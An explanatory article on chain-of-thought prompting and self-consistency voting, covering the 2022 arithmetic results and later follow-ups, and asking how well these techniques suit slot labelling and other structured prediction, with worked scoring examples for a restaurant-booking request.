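# Chain-of-thought prompting and its use for slot labelling and other structured prediction

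## Prompts, chains of thought and structured labels

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before it gives its final answer. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 and tested it mostly on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, where the answer is a single number, word or choice. Self-consistency, a companion technique from the same year, samples several chains for one question and takes the most common answer. Researchers soon tried both techniques on picking labelled pieces out of a text, such as the date and party size in a restaurant booking, or the people and companies in a news story. It is less clear that written steps help with this task than with arithmetic, partly because of what counts as a right answer.

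### How a prompt becomes an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. With "all" in place, "the" becomes the favourite at 0.77. For a starting text *x* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of these single predictions:

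$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and everything it has already written. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so it predicts the answer from those steps as well as the prompt.

A prompt is the text a language model is given to continue. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting works because answers are likely continuations of questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model trained on large amounts of text will give a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". Developers then train models on instructions and responses, which makes this behaviour more reliable.

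A prompt can also contain solved examples of the task, called exemplars. The usual terms, few-shot and zero-shot, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper's few-shot prompts held as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100, while its zero-shot prompts held only an instruction. Neither kind of prompt changed the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning, the dominant method until then, adjusts them by further training on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and needs a new set for each task.

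Brown and colleagues thought zero-shot tests could be "unfairly hard". Even someone who knows a lot about running may not know which columns to include in a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. Exemplars fix this problem. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that exemplars help mainly by showing the task and the output format, since even exemplars with wrong answers can improve results.

### One question, answered two ways

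The standard example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

With direct prompting, the prompt shows an exemplar about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, followed by only the answer, 11. The model then answers the apple question in the same style and wrongly gives 27. For chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues changed only the exemplar's answer, which now works through the sum (2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11) before stating the result. Given this prompt, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9. By the time it predicts the final number, it has already written "3 + 6 = 9", and copying that result is much easier than predicting the total directly from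 the question.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting does not need exemplars. They put the words "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and the resulting chain, followed by a second cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get the final answer. By 2026 much of this was unnecessary for ordinary use because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, developers now train models to produce such chains by default.

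### One request, four slots

In structured prediction the answer has several connected parts. Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar (2024), in *Promptly Predicting Structures*, describe it as making several decisions that depend on and constrain one another. The running example here will be a request to a booking assistant:

> book a table for four at Luigi's tomorrow at seven

The assistant needs two things from this sentence. One is the intent, a single label for what the user wants done, here something like `book_restaurant`. The other is the set of slots, the predefined fields that the assistant must fill to carry out the intent. The gold slots, meaning the answers that human annotators have fixed as correct, are party_size=four, restaurant_name=Luigi's, date=tomorrow and time=seven. Finding them is slot labelling, which many papers call slot filling. Each value is a span, a continuous stretch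 of words in the request. (Real users often pack several intents into one sentence. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding*, cite a figure of about 52 percent for an internal Amazon dataset. One intent is enough for now.)

*Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (Louvan and Magnini, 2020) treats slot labelling as a tagging task in which every word gets exactly one tag. B marks the first word of a slot, I marks any later word in it, and O marks a word outside any slot.

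| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| book | O |
| a | O |
| table | O |
| for | O |
| four | B-party_size |
| at | O |
| Luigi's | B-restaurant_name |
| tomorrow | B-date |
| at | O |
| seven | B-time |

There are no I tags because every gold span is one word long. A restaurant called Blue Door would need B-restaurant_name on "Blue" and I-restaurant_name on "Door". With *n* kinds of slot, the scheme has 2*n* + 1 tags. Four slots therefore give nine tags, and a ten-word request has 9¹⁰ possible taggings, about 3.5 billion. Exactly one of these is correct, and many are invalid because, for instance, they have an I tag with no B before it.

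Language models that generate text more often return the slots as pairs of names and values. A common format is JSON, a notation that programs can read directly:

```json
{
  "intent": "book_restaurant",
  "slots": {
    "party_size": "four",
    "restaurant_name": "Luigi's",
    "date": "tomorrow",
    "time": "seven"
  }
}
```

The two notations carry nearly the same information, but JSON leaves out positions. If "seven" occurred twice in a request, only the tags would show which one was the time. Wu and colleagues find word tags mainly in smaller classification models and name–value pairs in generative ones. The required format can cause errors even when the model has interpreted the request correctly.

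Named entity recognition and relation extraction are similar to slot labelling. Named entity recognition finds the spans that name people, organisations, places and other entities, and gives each one a type. Relation extraction finds pairs of entities and names the link between them, for instance that American Airlines is a unit of AMR Corp. Louvan and Magnini point out that slot labelling and named entity recognition are close enough that a tagging model built for either will basically work for the other.

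### Scoring a partly right answer

Suppose a model returns party_size=four, restaurant_name=Luigi's and time="tomorrow at seven". The output includes every relevant word, but it puts the date, "tomorrow", in the time slot.

Under the usual rule, which Louvan and Magnini trace to a 2003 competition in named entity recognition, a predicted slot counts only if its label and its span both match the gold answer exactly. The model made three predictions and two are correct, so precision, the share of predictions that are right, is 2/3. There are four gold slots and it found two of them, so recall is 2/4. Slot F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

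$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57$$

The one misplaced boundary counts as three errors, a false prediction (the long time span) and two missed slots (the date and the correct time). Jurafsky and Martin note the same oddity in named entity recognition, where tagging "Jane" instead of "Jane Villanueva" as a person produces two errors. A model that returned only the party size and the restaurant would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. Leaving out the date and time therefore scores better here than misplacing the boundary, though the output with the misplaced boundary is probably more useful to the restaurant. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) works through a flight request with the same numbers, where the receiver gets the destination and misses the date.

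Sentence accuracy is stricter. It is the share of requests for which the intent and every slot are right, and for this request it is 0. *OpenSLU* (2023), a software toolkit, calls it "exact match accuracy", *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) calls it "semantic accuracy", and Wu and colleagues' survey calls it "overall accuracy". Small error rates add up quickly under this measure. If a model got the intent and each of four slots right 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole request right only about 77 percent of the time.

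Researchers normally pool slot counts over a whole test set before computing F1. If the model labels a second four-slot request perfectly, the totals become six correct slots, one false prediction and two misses. Slot F1 rises to 0.80, while sentence accuracy is 0.50.

Under a looser rule, partial matching, a prediction can count as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the gold span. "Tomorrow at seven" then counts as the time, only the date is missing, and F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.86 for the same model output. Mehta and colleagues report a different loose rule, which requires only that the main word of the phrase match. Scores from papers with different matching rules are therefore not comparable, even when both papers report F1.

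A change in method can also raise the score for whole structures while lowering the score for their parts. Mehta and colleagues tested models on identifying who did what to whom. In "Elrond gave Aragorn the sword", for example, the giver, the receiver and the thing given must be separate phrases. They asked T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, one question per role. By the main-word rule, it answered 63.8 percent of the questions correctly, but it got every role right for only 36.2 percent of the verbs. Adding a search procedure that ruled out overlapping answers raised the score for complete structures to 38.8 percent but lowered the score for single answers to 62.1 percent. GPT-4, a much stronger model of the time, also scored higher on single answers (80.5 percent) than on complete structures (62.9 percent).

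### What a number does not have

The apple problem has one answer, and anyone who can do the sum can check it. The Luigi's request differs in a few ways that affect whether written steps are likely to help.

The labelling decisions depend on each other. "Four" by itself could mean four people or four o'clock. *DialoGLUE* (2020), a collection of dialogue tests, resolves this ambiguity for some requests by stating which slot the system expects. In the Luigi's request, the rest of the sentence resolves it, because "seven" is the better candidate for the time. The user's intent also helps. In Louvan and Magnini's example, "Hey Jude" is more likely to be a song than a film once it is clear that the user wants music.

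Slot boundaries have to be exact, and there is no simple way to correct them afterwards. When a model in Kojima and colleagues' experiments wrote "probably 375 and 376", their software took the first number. A rule like that cannot decide whether a time slot should hold "seven", "at seven" or "tomorrow at seven".

The correct boundaries and labels also depend on the dataset. SNIPS, a widely used set of requests to a voice assistant, has 14 slot types for restaurant bookings according to *Augmented Natural Language for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2020). They include a single `timeRange`, with no separate date and time. RESTAURANT8K, one of the datasets in *DialoGLUE*, has slots for date, time, number of people, first name and last name, and none for the restaurant. A booking prompt in *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) permits only the seven weekday names as the day and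 only the digits 1 to 8 as the party size. Applied to the same request, these conventions would give roughly the following:

| Label set | four | Luigi's | tomorrow, seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | party_size=four | restaurant_name=Luigi's | date=tomorrow, time=seven |
| SNIPS | party_size_number=four | restaurant_name=Luigi's | timeRange=tomorrow at seven |
| RESTAURANT8K | people=four | no slot | date=tomorrow, time=seven |
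| 2025 booking prompt | restaurant-bookpeople=4 | restaurant-name=Luigi's | restaurant-bookday=a weekday, restaurant-booktime=seven |

The span that counted as an error a few paragraphs ago is very likely correct in SNIPS. A fine-tuned model learns such conventions from its training examples. Louvan and Magnini list small neural networks that by 2016 had reached a slot F1 of almost 96 on ATIS, a set of about 5,000 air-travel queries, using only the words as input. A prompted model has only the information in its prompt, which can be very little. SNIPS has no slot descriptions, so *Linguistically-Enriched and Context-Aware Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) used only the slot names, turning `playlist_owner` into "playlist owner". In the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, by contrast, each of the 45 services has its own list of intents and slots with plain-language descriptions, according to *DarwinTOD*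 (2026).

A chain of thought for the Luigi's request might reason that "tomorrow" names a day and "seven" names an hour, so they belong in separate slots. This sensible reasoning gives the right answer for the running example but the wrong one for SNIPS. Thinking longer about the request would not reveal which convention applies, though an exemplar or a slot description could. Written steps are more promising for the 2025 booking prompt, where "tomorrow" is not an allowed value and the model has to turn it into a weekday. If the prompt states that today is Thursday, this is a small calculation like the one in the apples example.

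## Math word problems: how chain-of-thought prompting was introduced in 2022

Researchers trained models on written solutions for several years before anyone got the same behaviour from a prompt. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five answer options and a written explanation of the right one. Standard neural networks trained on these explanations scored 20 to 21 percent, about the same as guessing. Ling and colleagues' own system scored 36.4 percent. It built its explanation by running small operations, such as dividing one number by another, and then chose an option. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices per cake. It could not learn the task without the explanations, because there were too many possible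 calculations to search.

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, each with a solution in ordinary language. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but 5.2 percent after fine-tuning to give only the final answer.

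In the same year, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tried written steps, which they called a "scratchpad", on tasks with a fixed procedure in *Show Your Work*. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then answers 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did better the larger they were. To check whether the scratchpad models had simply learned more from richer training data, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. They found no significant benefit from the earlier training, so the steps seem to help mainly when the model writes them out when answering.

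Nye and colleagues also tried prompting alone. With four exemplars, a model with 137 billion parameters got 20.1 percent of polynomials right using a scratchpad and 8.8 percent without one. When the model had to predict the output of short Python programs, the figures were 26.5 and 11 percent. The 26.5 percent figure depends on a lenient marking rule. Under the original rule, accuracy was close to zero because the model kept calling its final value `v0` where the format required `output`. Slot labelling models also commonly produce the right content in the wrong format.

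Writing out steps could also lower accuracy. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model solved 5.1 percent of the test tasks, while the model that answered directly solved 10.3 percent. After training on 17,000 additional programs, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3 percent and the direct model fell to 5.1 percent. A model apparently has to be fairly good at writing the steps before they improve its answers.

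### Eight exemplars and five families of models

In a paper first released in January 2022, Wei and colleagues used prompting to get models to write out intermediate steps, without the training that earlier work had relied on. Each exemplar in their prompts has a question, a chain of thought and an answer. For arithmetic, they wrote eight exemplars by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight on every test except AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra set that Ling and colleagues had built. For AQuA they used four separate exemplars.

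The first version covered only LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google. Later versions added Google's PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, a model for program code. Each model generated one chain per question, always taking the most probable next token. Voting over many chains came later. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with direct prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting.

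| Model | Parameters | GSM8K (2 to 8 steps) | MultiArith (several steps) | SingleOp (one step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 13.5 → 3.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 41.8 → 46.6 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 10.7 | 24.9 → 27.2 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 87.9 → 85.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 73.2 → 76.2 |
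| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 90.9 → 88.8 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 → 63.1 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 93.1 → 91.8 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 94.1 → 94.1 |

The largest PaLM model drew attention by scoring 56.9 percent on GSM8K with only eight exemplars in its prompt. The previous best was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a verifier, a second model that scores many candidate solutions and picks one. These scores are now of historical interest, since reasoning models write out reasoning steps without being prompted to.

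Chain-of-thought prompting brought little or no gain on SingleOp, where a typical problem is to find how many bottle caps are in a box that held 7 after someone adds 7 more. The largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without it, and GPT-3 and Codex lost a point or two. One reason is that a model at 94 percent has little room to improve. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LaMDA had 27 points of room on SingleOp and gained only 3, compared with 37 on MultiArith. A one-step problem also has no intermediate result to write down. The same is probably true of labelling many slots. For example, it is hard to say what intermediate step would lead a model to recognise "Luigi's" as a restaurant name.

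### The early finding on model size

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100 billion parameters, though some smaller models in their experiments also improved. They called it an "emergent" ability, meaning one that nobody could have predicted from the scores of smaller models. The prompting tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and raised the 8-billion version's score on MultiArith, but it usually lowered scores for models below about 10 billion parameters.

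The small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, repeated themselves, or never reached an answer that software could read. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and classed 20 as failures to understand the question and 18 as a single missing step. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a good part of both kinds of error. For example, one problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

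The size threshold found in 2022 applied to prompting the small models of that year, but small models could write useful steps with suitable training. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 68.2 percent on GSM8K for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and more than 80 percent when a small verifier selected among its solutions. The model was trained on problems and Python solutions generated entirely by GPT-3.5. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that 80 percent would require a model with 10¹⁶ parameters.

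### Beyond arithmetic

The gains on commonsense questions were more uneven. The largest PaLM model's score rose from 68.6 to 77.8 percent on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts (would a pear sink in water?), and from 80.5 to 95.4 percent on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its score rose only from 78.1 to 79.9 percent, and GPT-3's fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

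Two of these tests are closer to what a booking assistant does. In Date Understanding, the model has to work out dates, such as the date ten days before a concert that was postponed by a day. PaLM's accuracy rose from 49.0 to 65.3 percent, which is encouraging for requests where the assistant has to convert "tomorrow" to a weekday. In SayCan, the answer is a robot's plan with several connected steps, such as finding an energy bar, picking it up, finding the user and putting it down. Accuracy rose from 80.8 to 91.7 percent, but the test has only 120 requests, so the gain amounts to 13 requests. The chain is also just one sentence that restates what the user wants before the plan begins.

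The two symbolic tests were artificial. One asks for the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The other asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's accuracy on two-word names from 7.6 percent to about 99 percent. With exemplars that contained only two-word names, PaLM also got 94.8 percent of three-word names and 63.0 percent of four-word names right, while direct prompting failed on these longer names. Wei and colleagues call the tests "toy tasks" because the exemplars already give the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new words.

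### Equations, dots and late explanations

Compared with a direct prompt, a prompt with chains of thought is longer, contains a calculation, and makes the model produce more tokens before the answer. Wei and colleagues ran three variants to separate these effects. The results shown here are the percentage of problems LaMDA solved. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are sets of easier word problems, and MAWPS includes SingleOp and MultiArith.

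| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

The equation variant tests whether a chain of thought needs words or only an equation. An equation alone gives most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv, about half on MAWPS, and none on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25 percent more in the second 20. When prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it first calculated that Mike scored 5 points in the second period, then added 4 to get the correct total of 9. The words therefore help mainly when the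 equation is hard to derive from the question.

In the dots variant, the model outputs as many dots as the equation has characters. The dots give the model extra tokens to compute with but no content, and this variant did no better than answering directly. Longer output alone therefore can't explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, at least for LaMDA and PaLM, the two models Wei and colleagues tested this way.

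Putting the chain after the answer also tests whether the explanations in the exemplars only help the model retrieve relevant knowledge. If they do, the order should matter little, since the exemplars contain the same text. On the coin problems, LaMDA scored 99.6 percent with the chain first and 50.2 percent, about chance, with it last. In the second case the model gave its answer before writing the explanation, so the explanation couldn't affect the answer.

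The GSM8K column is weak evidence by itself, because LaMDA solved so few of those problems that every variant scored between 5 and 15 percent. The other three columns and the coin test are more convincing. The style of writing mattered less. When two other authors wrote their own chains for the same exemplars, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent on GSM8K, slightly above the original 14.3. On the coin problems, however, it scored only 77.5 and 71.4 percent with their chains, compared with 99.6 for the original. For the task of reversing a list of five items, two authors could not find chains that worked, while a third wrote a prompt that solved it perfectly. A poor result from chain-of-thought prompting on a new task can therefore be due to the particular prompt.

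### Reading a hundred chains

A right answer doesn't guarantee sound steps, so Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in the right answer on GSM8K. Nearly all were logically and mathematically correct. They report two that were right by luck in the main text, but only one in the appendix. In the appendix's example, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The model calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went inside, but never subtracted them from 36. It gave 12 as the answer, which is also the number still sunbathing.

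Wei et al. also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to wrong answers. Of these, 8 percent had only a calculation error, 16 percent had the right reasoning but a wrong number in an equation, and 22 percent were missing one step. The other 54 percent needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question. LaMDA got about 86 percent of GSM8K wrong, so roughly 46 percent of all its chains had faults this serious.

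Correct answers to math word problems are rarely lucky, because a wrong method seldom produces exactly the right number. Wei and colleagues warn that lucky answers are much more common when there are only a few options, as in their commonsense tests. Choosing a slot name from a short list is closer to this case, so a correct label is weaker evidence of sound reasoning steps than a correct number is.

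### "Let's think step by step"

A few months later, Kojima and colleagues tested their prompt, which had no exemplars, on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used as their 175-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight exemplars with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 78.7 | 40.7 |
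| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt, with no exemplars, worked far better than giving eight exemplars without reasoning steps. There was no gain on easy sums, as in Wei and colleagues' tests, and the CommonsenseQA score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

Kojima and colleagues tried adding 16 different sentences to the MultiArith questions and found that the wording mattered. "Let's think" by itself gave 57.5 percent accuracy and "First," gave 77.3. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5, both close to the 17.7 percent for the question alone. So an added sentence helps only if it leads into reasoning. The winning sentence was the best of 16 on the same test, so its lead over the runners-up may be partly luck.

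The method ends with a second cue for the final answer, and the wording of that cue can badly distort a comparison. On StrategyQA, direct prompting scored 12.7 percent and chain-of-thought prompting 54.8, but almost all of that difference came from the wording of the cue. When Kojima and colleagues changed the cue to "The answer is", direct prompting scored 54.3 percent and chain-of-thought prompting 52.3.

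Their error analysis on CommonsenseQA includes a case similar to those seen in slot labelling. The question is where a well-used toy car is likely to be found, and the options include a child's room and a house. The model reasoned that toy cars are found in children's rooms, which are in houses, and so answered "house". The annotators had chosen the child's room, as had the model when it answered directly. Each step is true, but the steps don't indicate how specific the annotators wanted the answer to be. On another question, about what is needed to get in shape, the model chose three of the five options after reasoning, though only one was allowed.

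### Exemplars with wrong steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether written steps help because their reasoning is good, in which case exemplars with bad reasoning should hurt performance. They rewrote Wei and colleagues' exemplars with invalid reasoning. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The original chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version first calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45, and finally 45 − 6 = 39. The final answer is still correct, although the 6 does not come from the problem.

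They also tried other kinds of damage. In one, the numbers and sentences of a valid chain appear in the wrong order. In another, the chain is about a different problem, so the question about Leah's chocolates is followed by a calculation of the length of Patricia's hair. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for two versions of GPT-3 and for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on solved arithmetic problems with chains of thought.

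| Steps in the exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid, but about the question | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| In the wrong order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues say that prompting with invalid exemplars keeps 80 to 90 percent of the performance. Measured as a share of the gain over direct prompting, which seems fairer, the figure for text-davinci-002 is about 73 percent, which is still surprisingly high. Irrelevant chains were worse than no chains at all. When they read 20 of the model's outputs in that condition, Wang and colleagues found that 15 had drifted to other subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

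Although the exemplars contained invalid steps, the model's own chains were almost always valid when it reached the right answer, and on the whole they looked just like the chains it wrote after correct exemplars. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of the steps is unimportant. The model had learned arithmetic in training, and the exemplars mainly showed it that it should write out steps about the question in a sensible order. None of the changes Wang and colleagues made to the exemplars affected the performance of Flan-PaLM, which had already been trained to write out such steps.

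This robustness is useful for arithmetic, but Wang and colleagues point out that the models had in effect ignored what the exemplars demonstrated and relied on what they had already learned. In slot labelling, the exemplars may be the only place where a model can learn that "tomorrow at seven" is a single `timeRange` in SNIPS. A model that relied as heavily on its earlier training might still separate the date from the time. This is an extrapolation, since Wang and colleagues tested only arithmetic word problems and questions that combine several facts.

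### Filler tokens

Later work has qualified Wei and colleagues' result with the dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) identified artificial tasks on which models trained to use meaningless filler did as well with it as with a chain of thought. But filler did not help on the longer problems when the chains in the training data were adapted to each individual problem. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews work in which Goyal and colleagues improved models' reasoning by training them with dedicated "pause" tokens.

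More recent models can use filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without a chain of thought. It got 45 percent right, and 51 percent when the prompt included a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on) before the answer. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reported gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice tests from adding spaces, full stops and similar characters. That maximum probably overstates the typical gain, because the best character and the best number of them varied by model and test, and long runs of one filler, a padding token, severely lowered most models' scores.

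*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested filler text on two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to add two numbers that they first had to recall as facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and counting raised Kimi's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. On a task about the positions of letters, DeepSeek's score rose from 61 to 70 percent. Filler had no effect before the question and helped only between the question and the answer, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

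So Wei and colleagues were right that additional computation did not explain the benefit of a chain of thought in the models of 2022, but the dots variant can't show whether this is true of later models. Additional computation may account for some of the benefit in those models, though probably a small part. In these tests, filler added at most about 12 points, and a model that writes dots has no written step such as "3 + 6 = 9" to copy from.

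## Self-consistency: sampling many chains and voting on the answer

Wei and colleagues relied on one chain per question, so a single wrong step could spoil the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains instead and took the most common answer. (The first author is Xuezhi Wang of Google, not the Wang whose team tested exemplars with wrong steps.)

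Wang and colleagues give an example about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's single chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. Two other PaLM chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues expected that different correct methods would typically lead to the same answer, while mistakes would tend to lead to different ones.

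### How the vote works

Self-consistency uses the same prompt as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting but changes the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so it should produce the same chain every time. At a temperature *T* above zero it raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token at random from them. In the earlier textbook example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, so "all" is 1.33 times as likely as "the" at temperature 1 and 1.78 times as likely at 0.5. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for PaLM and GPT-3.

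The software draws *m* chains this way and reads the final answer from each one. For arithmetic, it takes the first number after "The answer is". It then picks the answer with the most votes:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

Here *aᵢ* is the answer at the end of chain *i*. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if that answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*.

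Wang and colleagues describe this as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means adding up the probabilities of all the chains that end in the same answer:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r,a\mid x)$$

where *x* is the prompt with the question and *r* is a chain. Suppose that one chain leading to 40 has a probability of 0.2, and three chains leading to 25 have a probability of 0.1 each. The most probable chain gives 40, but 25 is the more probable answer, with a total of 0.3. Real models can write far too many chains to add up, so self-consistency draws a sample and counts.

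The right answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. The table shows two invented votes on Henry's trip, each with ten chains.

| Answer | Errors scatter | Errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Four chains are right in both cases, but 25 wins the vote only when the wrong chains give different answers. Drawing more chains widens the gap. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 percent of its chains. If the other 60 percent split evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over 40 chains is right about 99 percent of the time. If the wrong chains all give the same answer, the vote is right only about 10 percent of the time, much worse than the 40 percent for a single chain.

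### What voting added in 2022

Wang and colleagues reused Wei and colleagues' exemplars, drew 40 chains per question and averaged the results over 10 runs. They tested four models, using two versions of one of them, GPT-3. The table gives accuracy with one chain at temperature zero and with the vote. The single-chain scores differ by up to a few points from those Wei and colleagues reported.

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Last letters, four-word names |
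|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 51.4 → 55.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 46.6 → 54.9 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 65.8 → 70.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 70.4 → 73.4 |

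PaLM and the newer GPT-3 each gained 17.9 points on GSM8K without any training. Their gains on CommonsenseQA were much smaller. The last column shows that voting can't recover an answer the model hardly ever gives.

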